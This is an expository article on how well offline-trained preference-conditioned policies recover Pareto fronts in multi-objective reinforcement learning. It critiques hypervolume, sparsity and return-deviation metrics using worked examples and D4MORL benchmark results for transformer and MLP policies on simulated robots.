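# How much of the Pareto front preference-conditioned policies recover from offline data

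## Preference weights, Pareto fronts and how recovery is measured

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it improves its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximize the total reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a single number is a poor summary of success. For example, the operator of a water reservoir has to supply farms downstream and keep the lake from flooding its shores, and a wind turbine that produces more power wears out sooner.

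The common workaround is to combine the objectives into one score before training. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that engineers then have to guess how to weight the objectives. Doubling the reward for power output may not double the power, so engineers have to train, check the result, adjust the weights and train again. The engineers also end up choosing a trade-off that the people affected by it should choose. A preference-conditioned policy lets users choose the trade-off when they use the system. It is a single neural network that takes preference weights as input. These are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each objective counts. A user who cares mostly about speed could enter 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for energy, and the network should adjust its behavior to match.

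Trial and error on real machines is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers are interested in training such a policy from recordings alone. The scores they usually report only partly measure how much of the range of possible trade-offs the policy can recover from those recordings.

### A robot with two rewards

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots. One of them, HalfCheetah, runs along a line and has two objectives, speed and energy saving. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, give its rewards at step $t$ as

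$$r^{\text{speed}}_t=\min\{4,\,v_t\}+1,\qquad r^{\text{energy}}_t=4-\sum_k a_{t,k}^2+1,$$

where $v_t$ is the forward speed, the $a_{t,k}$ are the components of the robot's action, and the 1 in each formula is a bonus for surviving the step. At speed 2, with squared actions that sum to 1, the robot earns the pair (3, 4). Running faster takes larger actions, so the first number tends to rise at the expense of the second.

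The formal model is a multi-objective Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function that outputs a vector with one number per objective. Most versions also include a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and is also a vector. A HalfCheetah episode lasts at most 500 steps, so neither of its two returns can exceed 2,500.

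Suppose five policies for this robot earn the invented returns (2, 10), (4, 9), (6, 7.5), (8, 5) and (9.5, 2), with speed first and energy second. One unit is 250 points of return, so the maximum on each objective is 10. A robot that stands still for a whole episode earns the first pair, because it collects 500 points of survival bonus on the speed objective and the full 2,500 points on energy.

Which of the five is best depends on the weights. For weights $\omega$ and an expected return vector $G$, the usual rule is to score a policy by the weighted sum

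$$\omega^\top G=\sum_i \omega_i\,G_i .$$

With equal weights, the five policies score 6, 6.5, 6.75, 6.5 and 5.75, so the middle one is best. At weights (0.2, 0.8), the policy that stands still scores highest, with 8.4. The second policy is best at (0.4, 0.6) with 7.0, the fourth at (0.6, 0.4) with 6.8, and the fastest at (0.8, 0.2) with 8.0. The standing policy is best for every speed weight from 0 to one third, and the fastest is best for every speed weight above two thirds. The other three are each best for part of the range in between.

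Some comparisons need no weights at all. A sixth policy with returns (5, 7) would be worse than (6, 7.5) on both counts, and nobody who values speed and energy would choose it. One return vector dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$G \succ G' \iff G_i \ge G'_i \text{ for all } i \text{, and } G_i > G'_i \text{ for some } i .$$

The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that no available policy dominates. None of the five policies dominates another, so if the robot had no other policies available, all five would be on the front. Each is also the best choice for some weights, but this isn't true of every policy on a Pareto front. If a policy at (6, 6.8) replaced the middle one, it would still be on the front even though no weights would select it.

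### Learning from recordings, with no true front to compare against

In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset of trajectories without interacting with the environment. Each trajectory records states, actions and rewards, and in the multi-objective case usually also the preference weights the recorded agent was acting on. The policy or set of policies that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. Because an offline agent cannot experiment, it has to infer from the recorded trajectories how to achieve a trade-off it has never seen, and it cannot check that inference before deployment.

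Ideally, researchers would measure recovery against the true Pareto front, which they can compute in small grid worlds. The robots have continuous states and actions, so researchers can't go through the policies one by one, and Hayes and colleagues list the front of every one of these robot tasks as unknown in their table of benchmark problems. Researchers instead have the results of other learning algorithms. The trajectories in D4MORL, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built, come from policies trained with the method that Xu, Tian and colleagues present in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*. This method uses evolutionary search to find what its inventors call an approximation of the Pareto set.

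Offline results are therefore reported alongside the behaviour policy's score. Zhu and colleagues describe that score as an upper bound, but one of their own results exceeds it. On Ant, a robot whose two objectives are distance along two different axes, their preference-conditioned multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) reached a hypervolume of 6.41 million, against 6.32 million for the expert policies it had learned from. Hypervolume, defined below, is the main score in this field. The margin is small, but no set of policies can beat the true Pareto front, which suggests that the experts fell short of it. Later search methods also claim better fronts. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports higher hypervolume than earlier algorithms on seven robot-control tasks. A policy that reaches 99% of the behaviour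 policy's score has thus roughly matched the policies it learned from, but the offline experiments cannot show how far those policies were from the best possible performance.

The test itself uses the simulator. For robots with two objectives, Zhu and colleagues feed the trained network 501 evenly spaced weight settings, run it five times at each setting and record the median return. They then discard every return vector that another one dominates and compute the scores from those that remain.

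### Hypervolume and sparsity

To compute the hypervolume of a set $P$ of return vectors, one first fixes a reference point $r$, normally a point that is poor on every objective. Each vector in $P$ then spans a box between $r$ and itself, and the hypervolume is the volume that the boxes cover together:

$$\mathcal{H}(P)=\int_{\mathbb{R}^n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } p\in P \text{ has } r\le z\le p\big]\,dz .$$

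With two objectives, hypervolume is an area, and a larger area is better. For the five policies and the reference point (0, 0), the vertical slices from left to right have areas of 20, 18, 15, 10 and 3, for a total of 66.

Sparsity describes how closely the solutions sit together. One sorts the values on each objective separately, squares the gaps between neighbours, adds them up and divides by the number of solutions minus one:

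$$\mathrm{Sparsity}(P)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{i,k+1}-x_{i,k}\big)^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of solutions in $P$, $n$ the number of objectives and $x_{i,k}$ the $k$-th value in the sorted list for objective $i$. Lower is better. The speed gaps in the example are 2, 2, 2 and 1.5, the energy gaps 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. Their squares sum to 32.75, and a quarter of that is 8.19. (With three objectives the word "neighbours" becomes loose, since two solutions adjacent in one sorted list may be far apart in another.)

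In one hypothetical case, the policy fails to recover the middle compromise on the front, and in another it fails to recover both extremes.

| Returns recovered | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (2, 2) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 66 | 31 | 361 | 8.19 |
| Without (6, 7.5) | 61 | 26 | 356 | 16.08 |
| Without (2, 10) and (9.5, 2) | 61 | 31 | 331 | 8.25 |

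Measured from (0, 0), both losses leave a hypervolume of 61 out of 66, or 92%. That figure greatly overstates how much of the front is recovered in the second case, where two of the five policies are gone, the range of speeds has shrunk from 7.5 units to 4, and the range of energy returns has halved. The robot that stands still has a hypervolume of 20 by itself, so a network that had learned only to do nothing, whatever the weights, would get 30% of the full score.

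The percentage also depends on the reference point. Losing the middle policy leaves 84% of the hypervolume measured from (2, 2), 92% from (0, 0) and 99% from (−10, −10). A point's contribution, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines formally, is the volume it adds to the rest of the set. The middle policy adds a rectangle 2 wide and 2.5 high, enclosed by its two neighbours, wherever the reference point lies. An end policy has a neighbour on only one side, so its rectangle extends on the other side to the reference value. Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−10, −10) raises the slow end's contribution from 2 to 12 and the fast end's from 3 to 18.

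With the reference point at (2, 2), the ends of the front add no hypervolume, so a set without them scores 31, the same as the full set. This point is the nadir, which combines the worst speed return and the worst energy return on the front. *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) describes the effect in general terms. Solutions on the boundary of the front contribute zero when the reference point is at the nadir, and their contribution grows as the point moves away. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) reports a related result for algorithms that search for the set with the largest hypervolume: the choice of reference point determines which parts of the front that set covers. Two hypervolumes are comparable only if they share a reference point, and even then their ratio does not correspond to a fixed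 difference in coverage.

Sparsity detects a hole in the middle of a front but can miss the loss of its ends. A hole nearly doubles the value, from 8.19 to 16.08, while losing both extremes raises it only to 8.25. Sparsity measures only the gaps between surviving solutions, so a front can shrink from its ends without any of those gaps widening, and the value can even improve. In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion planner, a model that generates future states and derives actions from them, on expert HalfCheetah data, once with all preferences and once without the 30% of trajectories at the two ends of the preference range. Without those trajectories, its hypervolume fell slightly, from 5.79 to 5.76 million, but its sparsity improved from 700 to 400.

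In the extreme case, a policy settles on nearly the same compromise for every preference. Returns of (5.9, 7.6), (6, 7.5) and (6.1, 7.4) have a sparsity of 0.02, about four hundred times better than the full front's, but they give a user practically no choice. Yuan and colleagues saw something similar when they compared ways of scaling the returns that guide their planner. The training data were D4MORL's amateur recordings, in which random perturbations alter the experts' actions. With the crudest scaling, hypervolume on the robot Walker2d fell from 5.03 to 4.02 million, while sparsity improved from 2,000 to 400. They suspect that inaccurate, uniform guidance led the planner to similar solutions for different preferences. Zhu and colleagues accordingly compare sparsity only between models that take the weights as an input and have roughly similar hypervolumes. This is a sensible precaution,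 but the HalfCheetah figures show that a front can lose its ends and still have a similar hypervolume.

Hayes and colleagues recommend against hypervolume because, they argue, its values correspond to nothing a user cares about. In one of their examples, an algorithm was learning to run a simulated reservoir, and one training iteration almost doubled the expected utility for users but raised the hypervolume by 30%. They add that hypervolume is unsuitable when users are known to have linear preferences, as the whole D4MORL setup assumes. For example, adding the policy at (6, 6.8) to the two compromises and the two extremes around it raises the hypervolume by 3.6, even though no user with linear weights would pick that policy.

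### Covering the front and obeying the weights

Both scores take a set of return vectors as their input. They contain no record of which weights produced which return.

A policy that recovers all five trade-offs and delivers each at the weights it suits has a hypervolume of 66 and a sparsity of 8.19. If two of its answers are swapped, a user who enters (0.2, 0.8), caring mostly about energy, gets the sprinter at (9.5, 2), and one who enters (0.8, 0.2) gets the robot that stands still. By their own weights, the first user's result drops from 8.4 to 3.5 and the second's from 8.0 to 3.6. The hypervolume and sparsity don't change, because the set of returns is the same. They would also be unchanged if the policy had learned the weights exactly backwards.

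Discarding the dominated returns also hides failures at individual weights. If the network responds to (0.45, 0.55) with a stumbling gait worth (3, 3), that return is removed before the score is computed, so the score doesn't reflect the poor result for a user who entered those weights. With 501 settings of the weights, many can fail this way without lowering the score, as long as the others trace the front. Zhu and colleagues mark such points in red in their plots of the fronts, allowing a tolerance of 3 to 8%, and find most of them on Hopper and Walker2d. No number in the results tables reflects these failures.

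A score that does take the user's side exists. The expected utility metric, which Hayes and colleagues prefer, is the average over possible users of the utility each one gets from the best policy in the set:

$$\mathrm{EUM}=\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{\pi\in S}u(G^\pi)\Big].$$

Zhu and colleagues set the metric aside because, they say, they assume linear rewards and cannot collect feedback from users. This reason is not convincing, since Hayes and colleagues compute the metric in their reservoir example without asking any user. They average over evenly distributed linear weights, and the same would work for the robots. For the five settings of the weights used above, the full set scores 7.39. Losing the middle policy lowers the score to 7.34 and losing both end policies lowers it to 7.19, so the metric separates two losses that look the same when measured from (0, 0).

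It would still not catch the swap, because the maximum in the formula means that each user picks a favourite from the whole set, whereas the user of a preference-conditioned policy enters weights and gets whatever return the policy produces. To measure how well a policy follows the requested weights, one has to drop the maximum and score each user's return by the weights that user entered. By this measure, the correct policy scores 7.39 and the swapped one 5.53. Zhu and colleagues also name this quantity, the weighted return at the requested weights, as the goal of training in their problem setup, but their benchmark tables report hypervolume and sparsity.

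### Return deviation

Yuan and colleagues introduced a score that does tie returns to weights. They wanted to know how a policy behaves at preferences missing from its training data. Let $O$ be the set of returns obtained at such preferences, and let $R_\psi(\omega)$ be a prediction of the best returns achievable for weights $\omega$. Return deviation is the average squared distance between the two:

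$$\mathcal{R}(O)=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{k=1}^{|O|}\big\lVert O(k)-R_\psi(\omega_{O(k)})\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

A lower deviation is better. Suppose the training data had contained nothing near (0.2, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.2), and the predictor correctly gives (2, 10) for the first and (9.5, 2) for the second. The obedient policy has a deviation of 0. The swapped policy misses by 7.5 on speed and 8 on energy both times, so its deviation is 120.25, even though its hypervolume and sparsity are the same as the obedient policy's.

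The score depends on the accuracy of $R_\psi$, a neural network that Yuan and colleagues fit to the non-dominated trajectories in the complete expert dataset, the one with no preferences removed. They say that this lets them know the "oracle's solution" for any missing preference. The oracle is the expert behaviour policy smoothed by a regression, so it has the shortcomings of both. When they trained the same kind of predictor on amateur data as part of their planner, a few recorded trajectories were better than the maximum it had predicted. They avoid this problem in scoring by always using the predictor trained on expert data. However, a planner trained on amateur data then has to match expert returns at preferences it never saw, so a large deviation may come from the poor recordings as much as from the missing preferences.

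A squared distance also ignores direction. If the predicted return is (6, 7.5), policies that achieve (7, 8.5) and (5, 6.5) both have a deviation of 2, although the first is better than predicted on both objectives. Equal deviations can also reduce the weighted return by very different amounts. With weights (0.2, 0.8) and a predicted return of (2, 10), moving along the front to (4, 9) gives a deviation of 5 and lowers the weighted return by 0.4. Keeping the same speed but wasting energy, which gives (2, 7.76), produces almost the same deviation but lowers it by 1.8.

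Return deviation excludes preferences that were in the training data. A policy that mixed up only users with those preferences would have perfect hypervolume and sparsity, and a return deviation of zero.

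## Transformer and MLP policies trained on expert data

Zhu and colleagues published D4MORL in 2023 with two preference-conditioned policies trained on it, a transformer, MODT(P), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), MORvS(P). Later methods have improved on both, but papers on those methods still use them as baselines. Expert data with full preference coverage is the easiest setting for these policies because the recorded robots performed well and the recordings span every trade-off the robots could achieve.

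The benchmark has six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including HalfCheetah and Ant. Walker2d and Swimmer trade speed against energy, as HalfCheetah does. Hopper, a one-legged robot, trades running against jumping, and a second Hopper task adds energy saving as a third objective. For each task, Zhu and colleagues recorded 50,000 trajectories in each of six settings, which combine two levels of skill with three ways of sampling the preference weights. The full dataset has 1.8 million trajectories and about 867 million time steps. The results below come from the expert trajectories with evenly sampled weights. The other settings perturb the experts' actions, cluster the weights around a balanced preference, or do both.

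### The policies behind the recordings

The experts come from PGMORL, the evolutionary method of Xu and colleagues, which trains a large collection of separate networks instead of one conditioned network. In a warm-up stage it assigns evenly spaced weights to a set of random policies and trains each policy on its weighted sum of rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After that it works in generations. In each generation the algorithm selects which policies to train further and with which weights, based on a prediction of how much each objective would improve. For every policy and every objective $j$ it fits the curve

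$$\Delta_j(\omega_j)=A\,\frac{e^{a(\omega_j-b)}-1}{e^{a(\omega_j-b)}+1}+c$$

to the record of earlier training, where $A$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the fitted numbers. The predicted gain rises with the weight on the objective and levels off at both ends. PGMORL then picks the pairs of policy and weights with the best predicted effect on a mixture of hypervolume and sparsity, trains them, and starts the next generation. An archive keeps every policy that no other policy found so far dominates.

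Zhu and colleagues use these archives as their expert ensembles. The ensemble has roughly 70 policies for Ant and 2,445 for three-objective Hopper, so the 50,000 trajectories come to about 700 per policy for Ant and 20 for three-objective Hopper. *MO-Playground* (Janwani et al., 2026) criticises PGMORL for producing a finite number of policies, which makes the front coarser. Only a minority of the trajectories lie on the front of their own dataset. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) counts 102 non-dominated expert trajectories for Ant, 223 for Hopper, 2,055 for Walker2d and 8,945 for three-objective Hopper.

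In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Walker2d, PGMORL also failed to recover the fastest, least efficient corner of the front, which MOEA/D, an older evolutionary method, did reach. Policies heading for that corner make no progress for a long time, so PGMORL, which predicts improvement from past progress, directs training elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much of this gap D4MORL inherited. Xu and colleagues report an average hypervolume of 4.82 million on Walker2d, whereas Zhu and colleagues measure 5.21 million for their behaviour policy. On Swimmer the two figures are 25,700 and 32,500. According to the notes that Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023) released with their code, Xu and colleagues supplied the trained policies for every task except three-objective Hopper. D4MORL also randomises the starting conditions, according to the notes, but only by about a thousandth in each parameter, which seems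 too little to explain the 26% difference on Swimmer. The behaviour policy's score is probably best read as the score of one particular ensemble, and a different run of PGMORL could have set a higher or lower benchmark.

### What a weight means in this dataset

Every recorded trajectory needs preference weights attached to it. PGMORL offers no obvious candidate, because it may train one policy with several different weights in turn. Zhu and colleagues therefore estimate each reference policy's preference from its returns:

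$$\hat\omega_i=\frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}.$$

Each trajectory in D4MORL comes from drawing weights at random, running the reference policy whose estimate is closest to them, and storing the drawn weights with the result. A speed weight of 0.6 therefore means that about 60% of the robot's total return comes from speed. In the weighted sum, by contrast, the weights describe how much energy return a user would give up for one more unit of speed.

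The five invented policies from the previous section show how far the two readings differ.

| Returns (speed, energy) | Speed weights for which its weighted return is highest | Estimated speed weight | Speed weights for which D4MORL's rule selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 10) | 0 to 0.33 | 0.17 | below 0.24 |
| (4, 9) | 0.33 to 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| (6, 7.5) | 0.43 to 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
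| (8, 5) | 0.56 to 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| (9.5, 2) | 0.67 to 1 | 0.83 | above 0.72 |

In this example, the weights on the policy's label nearly match the weights that suit it, but that depends on the units. At weights (0.3, 0.7), the rule selects the policy at (4, 9), which has a weighted return of 7.5, slightly below the 7.6 of the robot that stands still. If the energy returns were twice as large, the speed weights at which the middle policy has the highest weighted return would rise to between 0.60 and 0.71, while its estimated speed weight would fall to 0.29. A user who entered 0.29 for speed would then get the middle policy, with a weighted return of 12.4, instead of the robot that stands still, with 14.8.

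A constant bonus distorts the labels too. Adding 10 to both returns of every policy doesn't change which policy is best for any preference, but it narrows the range of estimated speed weights from 0.17–0.83 to 0.38–0.62. Five of the six real tasks include such a bonus, rewarding the robot on every objective for each step it survives. The exception, Swimmer, has by far the widest range of weights in its data. Yang and colleagues report that the weight on the first objective runs from 0.08 to 0.91 on Swimmer, 0.17 to 0.74 on Walker2d, 0.24 to 0.70 on Ant, 0.17 to 0.62 on HalfCheetah and 0.32 to 0.56 on Hopper. The lower limit for HalfCheetah is almost exactly the label of the robot that stands still, which gets one sixth of its total return from the speed objective.

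Zhu and colleagues restrict the weights to these ranges because they consider some preferences unachievable. For example, they rule out a Hopper with 100% of the weight on running because the robot cannot run without leaving the floor. This reasoning holds only if weights are shares of the return. If the weights instead define a weighted sum to maximise, the policy with the highest running return achieves "100% running", regardless of its jumping return. The ensemble includes a policy that runs better than the others, but none of its recordings are labelled 100% running.

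The 501 test settings run from 0 to 1, but on Hopper only about 122 of them fall inside the range of the recorded weights, so the network has to extrapolate at the others. If it repeats the behaviour it learned at the end of the range, the hypervolume doesn't fall. The labels affect how well a policy follows users' preferences, because a policy that imitated D4MORL perfectly would give users the proportions of return they requested, which need not be the best result by their weights.

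### From weights to actions

MODT(P) and MORvS(P) both treat control as supervised learning. The simplest method of this kind is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 method, adds the return-to-go as an input, which in training is the return the recorded robot collected from that step on. At test time the user supplies a target return instead, and the network produces the sort of action that preceded such returns in the data.

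MODT(P) extends the Decision Transformer to several objectives as follows.

1. It represents each time step by three tokens, one each for the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go has one number per objective.
2. It scales each objective's return to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the dataset, and multiplies it by that objective's weight. In the five-policy example with equal weights, a target of (6, 7.5) becomes (0.53, 0.69) after scaling and (0.27, 0.34) after weighting.
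3. It appends the preference weights to every token before the first layer. A HalfCheetah state of 17 numbers becomes a token of 19, and an action of 6 numbers becomes a token of 8.
4. A three-layer transformer processes the tokens of the last 20 steps and predicts the next action. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the recorded action.

Zhu and colleagues chose the third step, appending the raw weights to every token, because it worked best of the methods they tried. They first fed in the weights as a separate token, but the resulting models tended not to use it, and the predicted actions correlated only weakly with the preferences. They also tried embedding the weights separately and joining them to the other embeddings later, with and without an additional layer.

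The paper doesn't explain why the separate token failed. The history probably makes it redundant during training. Twenty steps of a sprinting robot's states and actions are enough to show that it is sprinting, so the transformer can predict the next action without using the preference weights. At test time, the history contains only the network's own actions and is empty at the start of an episode, so a policy that has learned to rely on it has little guidance.

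MORvS(P) uses an MLP that takes no history as input. It joins the current state, the preference weights and the average return-to-go into a single vector and maps this vector to an action. It is based on RvS, which Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a simpler alternative to the Decision Transformer. For both policies, the user's weights determine the initial target. At each step, the network chooses an action, and the resulting reward is subtracted from the target.

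The usual baselines are BC(P) and CQL(P). BC(P) is behaviour cloning with the preference weights as an extra input and no target return. CQL(P) is a preference-conditioned form of conservative Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each action and acts on those estimates. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes conservative Q-learning as keeping its estimates below the true values to counter the tendency to overrate actions.

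### A target the robot can reach

With one objective, users can set a return-conditioned policy's target to the highest return in the dataset. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) states that this requires "trajectory coverage", meaning that the data must contain trajectories from the starting state that reach a high return.

When objectives conflict, the same request breaks the condition. In the five-policy example, the highest recorded values are 9.5 for speed and 10 for energy. No trajectory comes near (9.5, 10), which combines the sprinter's speed score with the energy score of the robot that stands still. During training, high targets for speed appeared only with low targets for energy, so the data don't determine what the network should do when both are high. Zhu and colleagues warn on their project page against using the highest value seen, because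 the agent could not reach it under a different preference.

Their solution is to fit a linear regression from weights to returns on the expert trajectories and use its prediction for the user's weights as the initial target. A straight line fits better in D4MORL than one might expect, because the weights are shares of the return. If every reference policy had the same total return, each objective's return would be exactly proportional to its weight.

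However, real fronts bulge outwards, and a straight line cannot follow the curve. Fitting the regression to the five policies and their estimated weights gives targets of roughly $0.5+11.5\,\omega$ for speed and $12.6-12.4\,\omega$ for energy, where $\omega$ is the speed weight. For the middle policy, the target is (5.6, 7.0), which is lower in both objectives than the (6, 7.5) it can achieve. For the robot that stands still, the target is (2.4, 10.5), which no policy achieves. The targets are therefore too low in the middle of the front and too high at its ends. Judging by the results below, this seems to do little harm to the fronts in practice. Zhu and colleagues suggest that other regression or clustering methods could replace this one.

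The robots also suit this approach because they are almost deterministic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in a random environment, conditioning on a high return favours actions with a chance of a very good outcome over actions with a good average outcome. A recorded success in such an environment may be mostly luck. In these simulations, repeating the same actions from almost the same start should give almost the same return.

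### Results against the behaviour policy

The test follows the procedure from the previous section, except that three-objective Hopper has 325 weight settings (an appendix gives 351) instead of 501. These settings form a triangular grid with only about 25 points along each edge. The scores below are averages over three training seeds.

| Hypervolume | Behaviour policy | MORvS(P) | MODT(P) | BC(P) | CQL(P) |
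|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.32 | 6.41 | 6.21 | 4.88 | 5.76 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.73 | 5.54 | 5.63 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 2.09 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| Three-objective Hopper (×10¹⁰) | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 0.78 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.15 | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 5.21 | 5.14 | 4.89 | 3.74 | 3.21 |

MORvS(P) reaches 97% to 101% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume on the five two-objective tasks, and MODT(P) reaches 94% to 99%. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-evaluated both under a slightly different protocol and found only minor discrepancies.

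This result is better than Xu and colleagues' work would suggest. They had argued that one continuous family of policies cannot represent a Pareto set well. The policies in their archives fell into separate clusters, including four on Walker2d, each with its own gait. They therefore expected a universal network to be a compromise that is good for every preference without being optimal for any. But their evidence came from the parameters of many separate networks. A single larger network that receives the preference weights as input can apparently reproduce several gaits.

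Ant is the only task where a trained policy outperforms the expert policies that supplied its training data, and the margin is 1.4%. This may be because the ensemble has only about 70 expert policies, which leaves gaps along the front, and a network that accepts any preference weights can fill some of them with intermediate behaviour. Zhu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

On three-objective Hopper, MORvS(P) recovers 92% of the hypervolume and MODT(P) 91%. The shortfall is larger than on ordinary Hopper partly because there is a third objective. If every return on a front is too low by the same fraction and the reference point is zero, the hypervolume shrinks by that fraction once for each objective. Under those assumptions, the 8.3% deficit with three objectives means returns are 2.9% too low, while the 3.3% deficit on ordinary Hopper means they are 1.7% too low. The three-objective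 task is therefore harder, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. It also has far fewer recordings per reference policy. Even so, the data can support a higher score, since Yang and colleagues' policy later scored 3.80 on the task with 30% of the trajectories withheld.

The methods score almost the same on HalfCheetah. With the reference point at zero, the cap of 2,500 on each return limits the hypervolume to 6.25 million, and the behaviour policy reaches 93% of that, so the robot can be fast and energy-efficient at nearly the same time. A policy that responds poorly to the preference weights can therefore score well if it always finds a decent compromise. BC(P) reaches 96% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume on HalfCheetah, compared with 59% on Hopper.

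BC(P)'s weakness elsewhere is puzzling. In the expert data, all trajectories with similar weights come from the same few competent policies, so a target return should add little for a network that is already given the weights. Yet MORvS(P), which adds the target return and removes the history, scores 6.41 on Ant, compared with 4.88 for BC(P). Zhu and colleagues describe BC as a mapping from states to actions, but their list of settings gives it the past 20 steps, the same as the transformer. The difference in scores could therefore mean that the target return helps even with expert data, or that a history of states and actions hurts imitation.

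CQL(P) does well on Swimmer and HalfCheetah but fails on both Hopper tasks. On Hopper, its mean is 0.33 with a reported spread of 0.39, so at least one of the three seeds must have scored close to zero.

Zhu and colleagues write that MORvS(P) has the lowest sparsity in most environments, but this is true only if CQL(P) is excluded, since CQL(P) has the lowest value on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Excluding it is reasonable on Hopper, where its front has collapsed, but hard to justify on HalfCheetah, where it reaches 97% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume with a sparsity of 1,000, against 6,700 for MORvS(P). Of the two new policies, MORvS(P) has the denser front on four tasks, and MODT(P) has the denser front on Walker2d and three-objective Hopper.

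### Preferences that enter through the target

Zhu and colleagues also trained every model without the preference weights as an input.

| Hypervolume without weights as input | MORvS | MODT | BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 5.52 | 5.52 | 0.84 | 3.52 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 4.19 | 5.59 | 1.53 | 3.78 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 1.73 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Three-objective Hopper (×10¹⁰) | 2.53 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
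| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.19 | 2.49 | 1.68 | 2.08 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 5.10 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

Some of these scores, such as MORvS's 98% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume on Walker2d, are too high for policies with no information about the user's preference. MORvS does receive the preference, through its target return. A target of (9.5, 2), for example, indicates a preference for speed as clearly as weights would. According to the paper's main text, these versions have no preference information and receive a single weighted return. But a separate test on HalfCheetah compares single-number targets with vector targets, and the main table contains the scores for vector targets.

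In that separate test, replacing the vector target with one weighted sum lowers MODT from 5.59 to 4.43 million and MORvS from 4.19 to 2.89 million when the policies don't take weights as input. This is expected because very different trade-offs can have the same weighted return. At equal weights, for example, (4, 9) and (8, 5) both come to 6.5. With weights as input, the replacement has little effect. MODT(P) falls from 5.73 to 5.70 million and MORvS(P) stays at 5.78 million. Zhu and colleagues also report that vector targets greatly reduce the variation between seeds, but their table shows no such reduction for MORvS(P), since both standard errors round to zero.

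A policy can learn the requested trade-off from the preference weights, the vector target, or both, and on HalfCheetah either one is enough to recover most of the Pareto front. This test covers only HalfCheetah, where scores separate good policies from mediocre ones least well. On three-objective Hopper, the weights help far more, raising MODT's score from 1.05 to 3.38 and MORvS's from 2.53 to 3.42.

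### Why one time step is enough

The MLP clearly beats the transformer on Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. On the two Hopper tasks, the differences are within the reported errors.

The same pattern had already appeared with single objectives. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that RvS is competitive with the Decision Transformer and sometimes better, and raises the question of whether such a large model is necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that conditioning on the return, rather than the transformer, seems to make these methods work.

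A more specific reason applies to D4MORL, whose reference policies choose each action from the current state alone. The preference weights and the target already identify which policy to imitate, so earlier steps contain nothing more that would improve the network's prediction. History can also hurt performance if the network learns to continue its earlier behavior instead of following the weights. Without the weights, MODT scores 0.65 million on Walker2d and MORvS scores 5.10 million, which fits this account, although MODT does better on HalfCheetah.

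The comparison does not establish which architecture is better, because the two models had different amounts of training. MORvS(P) trained for 200,000 steps on every task, while MODT(P) trained for 20,000 steps on Ant, 80,000 on HalfCheetah and 400,000 on the Hopper tasks. Most other settings, including hidden layer size, were the same for both, so neither model was fully tuned. A transformer might also do better on a robot with incomplete sensors, where past observations contain information that the current one lacks, but D4MORL has no such task.

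Zhu and colleagues note that RvS becomes unstable when the target return is very large. The regression keeps MORvS(P) from using such targets.

### Where the dominated solutions cluster

Zhu and colleagues mark dominated points in red, and for every variant they trained, these points cluster on Hopper and Walker2d, even though each point is an average of 15 runs. Yet MORvS(P) has 99% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume on Walker2d. Users can get nearly any trade-off the experts offered, but entering the weights meant for a particular trade-off does not reliably produce it.

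They give no cause for the clustering, but falls probably contribute. When Hopper or Walker2d falls, the episode ends and the robot stops earning reward on every objective, so the result is very likely to be dominated. The experts almost never fell, with episodes averaging 499.9 steps on Hopper and the full 500 on Walker2d. The recordings therefore contain few examples of a robot recovering from a stumble, and an imitator's small errors can grow until it falls. In the amateur recordings, where perturbations introduce such errors, the average Hopper episode lasts only 388 steps, while Ant and Swimmer still complete all 500.

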